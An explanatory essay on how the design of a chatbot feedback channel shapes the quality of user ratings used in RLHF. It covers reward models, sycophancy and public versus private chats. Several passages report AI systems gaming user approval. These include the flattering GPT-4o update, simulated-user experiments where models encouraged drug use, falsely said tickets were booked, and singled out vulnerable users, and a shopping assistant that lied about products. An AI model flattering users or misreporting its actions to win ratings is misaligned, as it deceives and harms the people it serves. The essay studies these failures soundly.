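# How the design of a feedback channel affects the quality of user feedback for training AI

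## How user feedback reaches training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then adjust the model to make its replies useful and safe, and much of this second stage relies on people's judgments of replies. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their judgments, then trains the chatbot to give replies that the second model scores highly.

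Paid annotators following written guidelines supply many of those judgments, and users supply others. When a user clicks a thumbs-down, picks one of two replies or types "no, that's not what I asked", the company gets some evidence of what that person wanted. This evidence is attractive because annotators may not share users' goals.

A developer would like to learn the user's sincere intent, meaning what the person wants from the exchange for its own sake. But people's words and ratings depend on the setting. They may write for an audience, test the system, try to steer its training, or click whatever closes the feedback box. How closely feedback reflects sincere intent depends partly on the feedback channel, which is the interface and rules through which a user's words or ratings reach the developer.

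### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

Suppose a user pastes in a contract, asks for a summary, and clicks thumbs-down because the summary omits the termination clause. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation, which would include the contract, for up to five years. It separates the conversation from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* has a similar rule, which applies even to users who have opted out of training.

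The next step is filtering. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Removing misleading ratings is harder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Users tend not to reward a refusal, even a proper one, so a model trained on hearts can learn to penalise refusals. The team tried to screen out such examples with a small safety classifier but saw only marginal improvement, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety score later in training.

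The remaining records are preference data, which show which reply a person liked, or liked better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* separates rankings, which order several replies, from ratings, which score one reply at a time. Developers mostly train on rankings. A lone thumbs-down is a rating, but a developer can turn it into a ranking by pairing the disliked reply with another reply to the same request. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents a May 2023 version of ChatGPT's interface that collected such pairs directly, by letting users who regenerated a reply mark the new one as better, worse or the same. Other algorithms, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, can train on labels for single replies without pairing them.

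The usual next step is to fit a reward model, which predicts how well people will like a reply. For pairs, the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for experiments with paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the scores the reward model assigns to replies A and B. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it.

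Suppose the incomplete summary, A, scores 2 and a complete one, B, scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the user prefers A, but the user picks B. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the user's choice, which is 1.31 here and would have been 0.31 had the user picked A. The correction to each score is proportional to the model's error, here 0.73. With a step size of 0.1, A's score falls to about 1.93, B's rises to about 1.07, and the predicted chance for A drops to 70%. A real system adjusts the network's weights rather than the two scores, over many thousands of comparisons. The formula treats careless and mischievous votes the same as considered ones, and a vote that contradicts the prediction changes the model more than one that agrees with it.

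Meta's reward model instead estimated the probability that a single reply would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative, which is a strong assumption because many satisfied users presumably never press anything.

The developer can now train the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes replies to a prompt, and the developer scores them with several reward signals and updates the model to make higher-rated replies more likely. User ratings are one of these signals, alongside measures of correctness and safety. OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because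 the model flattered users.

Han and colleagues fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate replies and was trained on the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3. The higher weight also reduced helpfulness more, as measured by the reward model. When the team optimised too far, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which fits their observation that users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly.

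Lambert notes that some companies may use product votes only to compare models, not to train them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and the team recommends the score as one check on whether to release a model. Complaints have reached training in at least one documented case. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used replies that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

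### Explicit and implicit feedback

A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgment the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from what the user does or writes next. If the user with the contract had skipped the button and typed "you left out how I can terminate it", the developer could infer dissatisfaction from the message. Other implicit signals include whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. Arena, a website where visitors compare models, records whether a visitor highlights or copies a reply, according to its *Privacy Policy*.

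The heart is explicit feedback in the sense above, although Han and colleagues call it "implicit", because a user who long-presses a reply and chooses an emoji is deliberately giving a judgment.

### Five properties of a feedback channel

Two channels can carry the same thumbs-down under very different conditions. Five properties describe most of the difference:

- Audience: who can see the exchange and the rating.
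- Identity: whether anyone can tie them to a person, through an account, an IP address or the text itself.
- Retention: how long the record lasts. A logged channel stores exchanges for possible later reading or use; an ephemeral channel deletes them, or promises to, after a short time.
- Stated use: what the company tells users about how it will use their words and ratings, including for training.
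- Form of the question: how the interface asks for the judgment, if it asks at all.

The word "private" can mean hidden from other people, hidden from the company's staff, or kept out of training, and one does not imply another. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a temporary chat is not used for training, but Google keeps it with the user's account for 72 hours, and human reviewers may still see it for safety purposes. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats are also kept out of training, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. For chats in general, OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason.

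According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone with a link shared from a personal account can read the conversation, even if the user has turned off training. For a time, users could also tick a box to let search engines find their shared chats. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI removed this option after Fast Company found more than 4,500 shared links in Google's index.

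Rating a reply can make a chat less private. When a Gemini user turns off the setting that keeps activity, Google does not train on new chats unless the user sends feedback. Along with the feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats as context, including uploaded files. Trained reviewers read the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Users who have taken the most care over privacy therefore lose the most of it by rating a reply, and some of them will probably not rate. OpenAI's policy on rated temporary chats in ChatGPT is less clear. The company excludes temporary chats from training but reserves the right to train on any conversation that a user rates, and its article on temporary chat does not cover chats that fall under both rules.

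The table compares seven channels on the five properties, using terms that the companies published or had in force between June and December 2026. Grok is the chatbot inside the social network X, where users can call on it in public threads. X's help page gives the training terms. Arena's *FAQ* explains how voting works on that site. WildChat was a free research chatbot that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) used to collect conversations for publication. Donated histories are past chats that participants export and give to researchers. Their terms differ between studies, so that row gives the usual arrangement.

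| Channel | Audience | Identity | Retention | Stated use | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat with thumbs buttons | The user; authorised staff and contractors | Account; Anthropic separates rated chats from the user ID | Anthropic keeps rated chats up to 5 years | OpenAI may train on a rated chat despite an opt-out | Thumbs up or down; sometimes a choice between two replies |
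| Temporary chat | The user; staff or reviewers for safety | Account | OpenAI: up to 30 days; Google: 72 hours | No training on the temporary chat | No special question |
| Public arena | Arena; model developers; the public, for the data that Arena releases | Optional account; Arena de-identifies what it shares | Anyone can copy and keep released data | Votes rank models; some feedback goes to developers | Blind vote between two replies |
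| WildChat | The researchers, then anyone | No account; hashed IP address and rough location | As long as necessary; the public copy has no end date | Two consent screens, one about publication alone | No rating button |
| Grok replies on X | Anyone who can read the thread | X account | X removes deleted Grok history within 30 days, with exceptions | Training unless the user opts out; a rating overrides the opt-out | Thumbs buttons; likes, reposts and replies in the thread |
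| Shared ChatGPT links | Anyone with the link | Anonymous by default, though the text may name the user | Until the user deletes the link | The training setting does not affect the link | None; the user chooses what to share |
| Donated chat histories | The research team; others if participants agree | Usually a participant code, though the text may identify the person | The consent form sets the period | The consent form explains it | Usually none; researchers may add a questionnaire |

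### How researchers collected WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so outside researchers studying user feedback rely on a few open collections. The two best known each hold about a million conversations, collected through different channels.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and demos. Anyone could use them for free without an account. Visitors agreed to the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirmed in a pop-up that the researchers could publish it. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, the service logged about 2.7 million turns, each a user's message with its reply. The researchers joined these into conversations by matching the earlier text, IP addresses and browser details. They held back 14,743 conversations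 for a benchmark and released 1,039,785, from 204,736 IP addresses.

Before releasing the conversations, Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. They also replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. They acknowledge that the hashes and browser details could still let someone link several conversations to one user. The interface had a text box and a "Run" button, so any sign of how a user judged a reply has to come from what the user wrote next.

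*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from 210,479 IP addresses on the website that later became Arena. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two unnamed models picked at random, or compare two they chose themselves. The service was free and needed no registration, and visitors gave consent through the terms of use rather than by answering a separate question about publication. A public leaderboard of models gave people a reason to return.

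Visitors to this site voted on replies, but the released collection leaves out the votes; a separate set of 33,000 Arena conversations includes them. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned one small model on 39,000 conversations selected by user votes for open models, and another on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first model scored lower, 5.86 against 6.03 on a ten-point test of conversation. It had less text to learn from, which makes the comparison less clear, but Zheng and colleagues mainly attribute its lower score to the weaker answers of the open models. Voters can only choose the better of the replies they are shown, so the winning reply may still be poor.

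### Errors that a channel can introduce

Survey researchers have long had names for several ways that answers differ from what people think or want. One is social desirability bias, the tendency to report what others approve of and hide what they disapprove of. A user who expects staff to read a chat about drinking may understate how much they drink. This is a loss of candour, the willingness to say what one thinks or wants even when it is embarrassing or unwelcome.

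Satisficing means answering with so little effort that the answer carries little information. Someone facing two long replies may click the left one to get on with the work. In the contract example, if one voter in five clicked at random, the share choosing A would fall from 73% to about 68%, and the reward model would fit a gap of 0.78 between the scores instead of 1.

Selection bias arises because people who give feedback differ from those who do not. The hearts on Meta AI clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns little about what people want from other tasks, such as writing a spreadsheet formula. The channel can also affect who uses the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a chatbot without registration attracts people who want conversations they would avoid under an account.

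## Stating what the feedback should measure

Social desirability bias, satisficing and selection bias all move feedback away from a true value, so a developer must decide what that value is before measuring them. "Whether the user liked the reply" is too vague, because the user with the contract might like the summary on first reading and dislike it a month later, when they try to leave the contract and discover what the summary omitted.

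### Five things a rating might reflect

| Term | Meaning | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere intent | What the user wants for its own sake | To learn what signing would commit them to |
| Candour | Willingness to say what they really think | Admitting that they didn't understand the contract |
| Momentary reaction | How the reply strikes them as they finish reading | "Short and clear" |
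| Considered judgment | What they would say after thinking it over with the relevant facts | "It left out the termination clause" |
| Long-term interest | What is good for them over months or years, whether or not they recognise it | Staying out of a bad contract |

Candour describes how a user reports an opinion, while the other four are things a user might report. For example, a user can be candid about a first impression that turns out to be wrong.

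A user's sincere intent is whatever they would still want from the reply if nobody else could see the exchange, they already knew how capable the model was, and nothing they typed could affect its training. A request for a wedding speech is sincere by this test even though the user wants to impress the guests, because the guests will hear the speech, not read the chat. The test excludes provoking the chatbot to get a funny screenshot, since the user wants other people to see the exchange.

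People sometimes have no settled preference for feedback to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever was in front of them. The paper suggests checking whether a judgment holds over time and under different wording, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related views. In the paper's own analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper accepts that people probably do have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another.

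A considered judgment also depends on when the developer asks for it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports what happened when they look back with their later preferences. A later judgment isn't necessarily better, since the conversation may itself have changed what the person believes. But developers can collect one, for example by asking users what they think a week later. Long-term interest is harder to use as a benchmark because someone else may have to decide what is good for the user.

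### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks how to read their partner's messages in secret, and gives a thumbs-down when the chatbot refuses. The request and the rating are both sincere, and the rating may even be the user's considered judgment. Training on it would still be a mistake because of the harm to the partner, which the rating was never meant to measure. A developer who treats such ratings as noise will misjudge how honest users' feedback is, so it makes sense to record what the user wanted separately from whether the chatbot should provide it. The same applies when users praise replies to improper requests.

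Someone who privately enjoys flattery is a harder case. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed users excessively, or a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint), even though nobody in the chat was pressuring them to do so.

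In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests people can tell the two qualities apart if asked about them separately. People also don't always prefer more sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant had higher average satisfaction than either of two sycophantic versions, although a deliberately objective version scored well below the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41).

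Whether approval of flattery is a good target depends on what the person wanted. Someone who asks for a pep talk before an interview sincerely wants encouragement, but someone who asks whether to put their savings into a business plan probably wants an accurate answer, even if they enjoy the praise.

The third case is a tester, such as an Arena visitor who asks two models to count the letters in a word after counting them personally. The tester has no use for the answer, so the vote contains little information about sincere intent. It may still be very good evidence of correctness, because the tester already knows the answer, unlike a user who needs it. The vote is weaker evidence about length, tone or level of detail, which matter mainly to someone who will use the reply. If the tester types only "hello" and picks a winner, the vote may not reflect any preference.

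### Splitting the error in an average rating

Take considered judgment as the benchmark, and suppose a company wants to know what share of its users are satisfied. The error in its average rating has two parts:

average rating received − average considered judgment of all users

= (average rating received − average considered judgment of raters)

\+ (average considered judgment of raters − average considered judgment of all users)

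The first bracket is misreporting among raters. The second is the difference in average judgment between raters and all users. When few people rate, this is close to the difference between raters and non-raters. The equation always holds because the raters' average judgment is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out.

Suppose 70% of all users are satisfied on reflection, 60% of raters are, and 75% of the ratings are positive. Misreporting adds 15 points and raters' lower satisfaction subtracts 10, so these two large errors mostly cancel and the dashboard is only 5 points too high.

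Fixing either error alone would move the share of positive ratings further from the correct figure of 70%. If the company made ratings so private that all misreporting stopped, the share would fall to 60%, which is 10 points too low. If it instead recruited raters who matched the user base but still misreported by the same 15 points, the share would rise to 85%, which is 15 points too high. A company that judged either change by whether the share moved closer to 70% would reject an improvement.

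Errors can also cancel within the first bracket. Suppose 60 of 100 raters are satisfied, but 5 of them click thumbs-down by mistake and 20 of the 40 dissatisfied raters click thumbs-up. The result is again 75 positive ratings. The net error is 15 points, but 25 of the labels are wrong, and a reward model trains on the individual labels.

The name "misreporting" is slightly misleading, because the first bracket includes honest reports of a momentary reaction. Suppose 72% of raters liked the reply when they finished reading it. Then only 3 of the 15 points come from people clicking something other than what they felt, and the other 12 come from people who would change their minds. More privacy could remove at most the 3 points. Removing the other 12 would require asking people later or giving them more information before they answer.

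The second bracket can change even if the interface stays the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, and warn that these differ from ordinary traffic. They add that as models improve, fewer people may rate a reply because of a basic failure, so other kinds of conversation would make up a growing share of the ratings. To estimate the two brackets, a company needs considered judgments from some raters and from some people who never rate. The judgments from people who never rate also help it correct for their absence from the ratings.

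### What people choose and what they later endorse

The gap between a momentary reaction and a considered judgment also affects implicit feedback. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl. That would be fine with salad, but the guest would rather the crisps were taken away.

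Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's utility. Each item in a feed is worth v on average while the reflective self is still interested, and costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self carries on to the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If the user visits at all, then on average:

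utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the items after that.

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user views 5 items and gets utility 5. At p = 0.5, the session lengthens to 6 items and utility falls to 4. At p = 5/6, the session reaches 10 items and utility is zero. Beyond that point the reflective self does better by never visiting, so session length drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

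A platform could also have reached 10 items by making the content interesting for longer. With q at 0.9 and no moreishness, the average session is 10 items and utility is 10. Even a company that cares only about its users can't distinguish this from the previous case by session length alone. In its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To do that, it needs some measure of benefit besides time.

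The model has limits here because Kleinberg and colleagues built it for feeds of posts and videos, and they assume that the reflective self's wishes are the ones that count. They also show that moreishness can accompany quality, in which case longer sessions are a good sign up to a point.

Explicit ratings can fail in a similar way. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with a chatbot's help. Each person had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, but couldn't see the products' features. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the service again. The experiment compared two chatbots, one trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

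| Training feedback | Rating after the chat (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Ratings at the end of the chat were slightly higher for the worse of the two chatbots. In simulated tests, the model trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. The evidence is more limited than the table might suggest, because a language model supplied the training ratings and the participants were shopping for products that met someone else's requirements. But the second rating required only one extra fact, which many real services could supply.

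Sharma and colleagues found a related pattern in real ratings. Conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users handed value judgments or personal decisions to Claude, received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments, and these users often voiced regret. It was above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. Asking these users later would help only if they had learned the truth by then. The data also can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply.

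### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users is the best-documented case of these problems in a deployed chatbot. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

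OpenAI introduced the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alongside other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in its early assessment OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

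OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the model. Before launch, it gave the model to a small share of users and compared ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought the new version felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched it.

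This happened without anyone needing to perform for an audience or hide an opinion. Users rated the replies in their own chats, and many of them seem to have liked what they got.

### Training on simulated users

Real companies change many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead trained models on thumbs from simulated users. They wrote four kinds of scenario, with 128,000 opening prompts in all:

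- In 76,800, a user discussed a problem such as drug use with a chatbot therapist.
- In 25,600, a user wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In 12,800, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool failed.
- In 12,800, a user asked a political question that revealed their own views.

A second language model simulated the user and rated the replies. The team labelled the highest-rated conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training.

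Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy assistant encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted permission, and the booking assistant falsely told users that it had booked their tickets. More candid feedback from users would not have fixed either problem, because the therapy users approved of something that was bad for them and the booking users had not seen the error message that would have made them object.

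In a further experiment on the therapy scenario, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An average rating would hide this almost completely. Standard published tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it either, because the trained model scored no differently from the original.

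The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The team wrote the scenarios to bring out these behaviours and concede that the feedback in the first-time-harm scenario was unrealistic. The results show what this kind of training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would.

### Was the problem only the weight?

One reply is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a useful signal and OpenAI gave them too much weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached this conclusion. OpenAI's account partly supports it. The company says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that a stronger main signal had previously kept sycophancy down. Meta's experiment with hearts also had worse side effects when hearts had more weight.

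Lowering the weight on predicted thumbs protects users best where another signal scores bad answers lower, and personal advice often lacks such a signal. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 4 points higher on predicted thumbs. The frank reply has the higher total as long as the weight on thumbs is below 0.25. But if the user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother, the main signal may score both replies equally. Then any positive weight on thumbs gives the flattering reply the higher total.

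The test before launch is a stronger objection to this reply. Users in that test favoured the sycophantic version, and because they were judging finished models, weighting during training could not have distorted their preferences. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also included the version that the company restored among the recent updates he called too sycophantic. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the therapist remained harmful even when ordinary safety data made up as much as 75% of the training mix, although adding such data is only roughly equivalent to lowering a weight.

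OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That changes what the company measures as well as how much the measurement counts. Neither of its two posts gives the weight on the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or reports a version trained without it, so outsiders can't say how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. Its weight probably explains some of what happened in training, but not the decision to launch, which relied on the same kind of momentary approval.

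## Deciding who can see the conversation and the rating

Some feedback may be performative, meaning that the words or ratings are aimed at an audience other than the system addressed. For example, someone who questions a chatbot in a public thread may be writing partly for the people reading along. An audience can't explain, however, why users approved of the flattering GPT-4o in their own chats.

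A developer can choose separately who sees the conversation and who sees the rating. Evidence on the effect of the audience is weaker for conversations, because researchers mostly have to compare collections that differ in many ways besides who could see them. For ratings, online marketplaces have changed who could see them, or when, while keeping most other things the same.

### Asking Grok in front of other people

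X users prompt Grok by tagging it in a post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled its answers between 7 March and 28 May 2025 and matched 169,137 of them to the posts that prompted them. A language model then classed 36.6% of the prompts as requests for information, 17.8% as requests to verify a claim, 12.5% as debate and 9.9% as humour. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of two research assistants on a test set of 500, so small differences between categories are unreliable.

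About 77% of the users in the sample of Grok prompts appeared only once. That probably overstates how many people tried Grok once and left, because someone who asked it ten times could easily appear only once in the sample. Users who appeared more than once were debating in 18.6% of their prompts, compared with 10.3% for the others.

In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok, with about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. Software grouped the threads into 1,112 topics. Political and social disputes dominated the ten largest topics, which included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, Turkish–Kurdish relations and vaccine safety. One user asked Grok which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that people use Grok more as an arbiter in public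 arguments than as a general assistant.

Bobek and colleagues instead conclude that putting an assistant on social media does not fundamentally change what people use it for. Much of this disagreement comes from what each team classified. "Is this true?" looks like a request for verification when the prompt is read alone, but in the context of the thread it can be a move in an argument. Migliarini and colleagues also started from Grok's replies and worked back up each thread, which they say may favour busy or controversial discussions. Ten topics out of 1,112 may also cover only a small part of the threads.

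One-to-one chats look quite different. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per IP address. Explanations were the most common task, followed by looking up information, writing code, editing text and writing stories. Only 0.7% of the conversations touched on politics or religion, whereas Bobek and colleagues found politics in 38% of exchanges with Grok. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the WildChat figure comes from a list of topics that could harm the user if they became known, so GPT-4 may not have counted a neutral question about an election. But the gap is so large that the difference in labelling probably explains only part of it.

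Grok threads average about 6 messages and WildChat conversations about 5. The difference looks larger in the averages that Migliarini and colleagues list, 6.01 turns for Grok and 2.54 for WildChat, because a WildChat turn includes the reply, while each post in a Grok thread counts as one turn.

These collections don't show how much of the difference in topics comes from the audience, because at least three other things changed with it. X attracts people who want to argue about the news, while WildChat attracted people who wanted free access without an account. Nearly 80% of the prompts to Grok were replies to an existing post, so another person had usually chosen the subject before the user typed anything. Grok could also draw on live posts, which makes it a natural place to ask about the morning's events but a poor place to debug a long program. A fair test would take people who had just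 tagged Grok, randomly send their answers to either the thread or a private chat, and compare what each group asked next.

### Questions meant for someone else

There is some evidence that people write some of their messages to Grok for other people to read. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims about subjects such as vaccines and elections. In half, the user made the correction directly, and in the other half the user brought in Grok, sometimes just by asking it whether the claim was true. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the 50 corrections through Grok had.

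If people have noticed this, some will ask Grok questions they already know the answer to, though the study had no access to users' motives. The comparison probably exaggerates the protection. A correction needed at least one reply to enter the sample, and Grok's own answer might have counted, whereas a direct correction needed a reply from another person. Asking whether a post is true is also milder than calling it false.

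A developer who trains on these exchanges could misread them. Suppose a user asks Grok whether a politician's claim is true, and complains when it carefully answers that the claim is partly right. In a private chat, the complaint would suggest that the answer was unclear or incomplete, but in the thread it may mean only that the answer didn't embarrass the politician's supporters. Most of the request's purpose depends on other people seeing the exchange, so it fails the test of sincere intent.

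People may also overestimate their audience. The median reply from Grok in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies, and they suggest that Grok may work more like a private resource than a public one. Migliarini and colleagues report an average of 38.8 likes per reply. Both figures can be right if a few replies in viral threads collect most of the likes. Users can't know in advance which threads will go viral, so the possible audience may influence their wording even when the actual audience is tiny.

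### Sharing an account with people one knows

A small audience can matter a lot if its members know the user. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared paid accounts for AI services, mostly ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people about the practice. Of those surveyed, 92% shared with family, friends or colleagues. These services are designed for one user per account, so everyone who logs in sees the same list of past chats.

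Privacy came up most often when people described the rules of sharing, and many thought co-users shouldn't read each other's chats. Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted they had. Some were curious, while others wanted to check on a younger sibling or learn how other people wrote their requests. Reading other people's chats also reminded them that others could read theirs.

One participant responded by switching to more formal and polite language. Another considered asking for a fortune reading, which requires a birth date, but decided against it. Others asked what they wanted but deleted the chat afterward, used a temporary chat, or opened a separate free account for private questions.

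A developer would find these reactions hard to detect. The polite request looks like any other request, and the fortune reading leaves no trace. The questions that users moved to a temporary chat may be missing from the training data, because OpenAI and Google don't train on such chats. The remaining record has too few embarrassing questions, and the developer can't tell from its ratings how well the chatbot handles them.

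Some interviewees wanted other people to read their chats. One improved the English in a practice exercise because co-users might see it, and another left chats hoping they would influence the others. A third, after a fight with a girlfriend, asked the chatbot whether she was the one at fault. She read the chat and challenged it. If that participant had given the reply a thumbs-up, it would have been unclear whether the rating meant the reply was helpful or was intended for the girlfriend to see.

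More surprisingly, some people preferred to share with strangers. "With close friends, I became more self-conscious, almost shy," said one, who had turned down an offer to share with friends and used a service that matches strangers instead. Another felt more at ease sharing with a brother's work acquaintance than with the brother. This makes sense if people fear the opinion of someone they will meet again. But sharing with strangers raised a different worry, as people who split the cost of an account were more concerned about leaking personal data. People may therefore hold back embarrassing questions when friends can see the conversation, and birth dates and job details when strangers can.

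This is good evidence that people censor themselves, but it doesn't reliably show how often. Song and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, online posts and referrals, and relied on self-reports. They didn't compare anyone's shared account with that person's private one. The people who care most about privacy presumably don't share accounts, so the study would have missed them.

Still, the interviews suggest that developers should worry more about who can read a conversation than about how many people can. A user may feel freer to ask an embarrassing question when a contractor they will never meet can read it than when a sister who shares their password can. A company that sells family or team plans could therefore encourage candour by giving each person a separate history, without changing its own access. Whether the company can trace a chat to a person is a separate issue, on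 which there is evidence from surveys.

### Chats that people chose to post

Many public conversations with chatbots began in private, and the user posted them afterwards. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, searched Twitter for screenshots of ChatGPT up to 2 May 2023. They used text recognition to extract 507,714 exchanges, and sorted 6,553 by purpose:

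| Purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Search for specific information | 35.6% |
| Questions about the chatbot's own preferences or views, or requests for a personalised answer | 26.4% |
| Help with business or creative tasks | 22.0% |
| Conversation | 6.3% |
| Humour, wit and riddles | 4.9% |
| Other | 4.9% |

The categories describe what the user asked for, not why they posted the result, which may explain why there are fewer jokes than one might expect. A user might have posted a search for a politician's biography because the answer was useful or because it was absurdly wrong.

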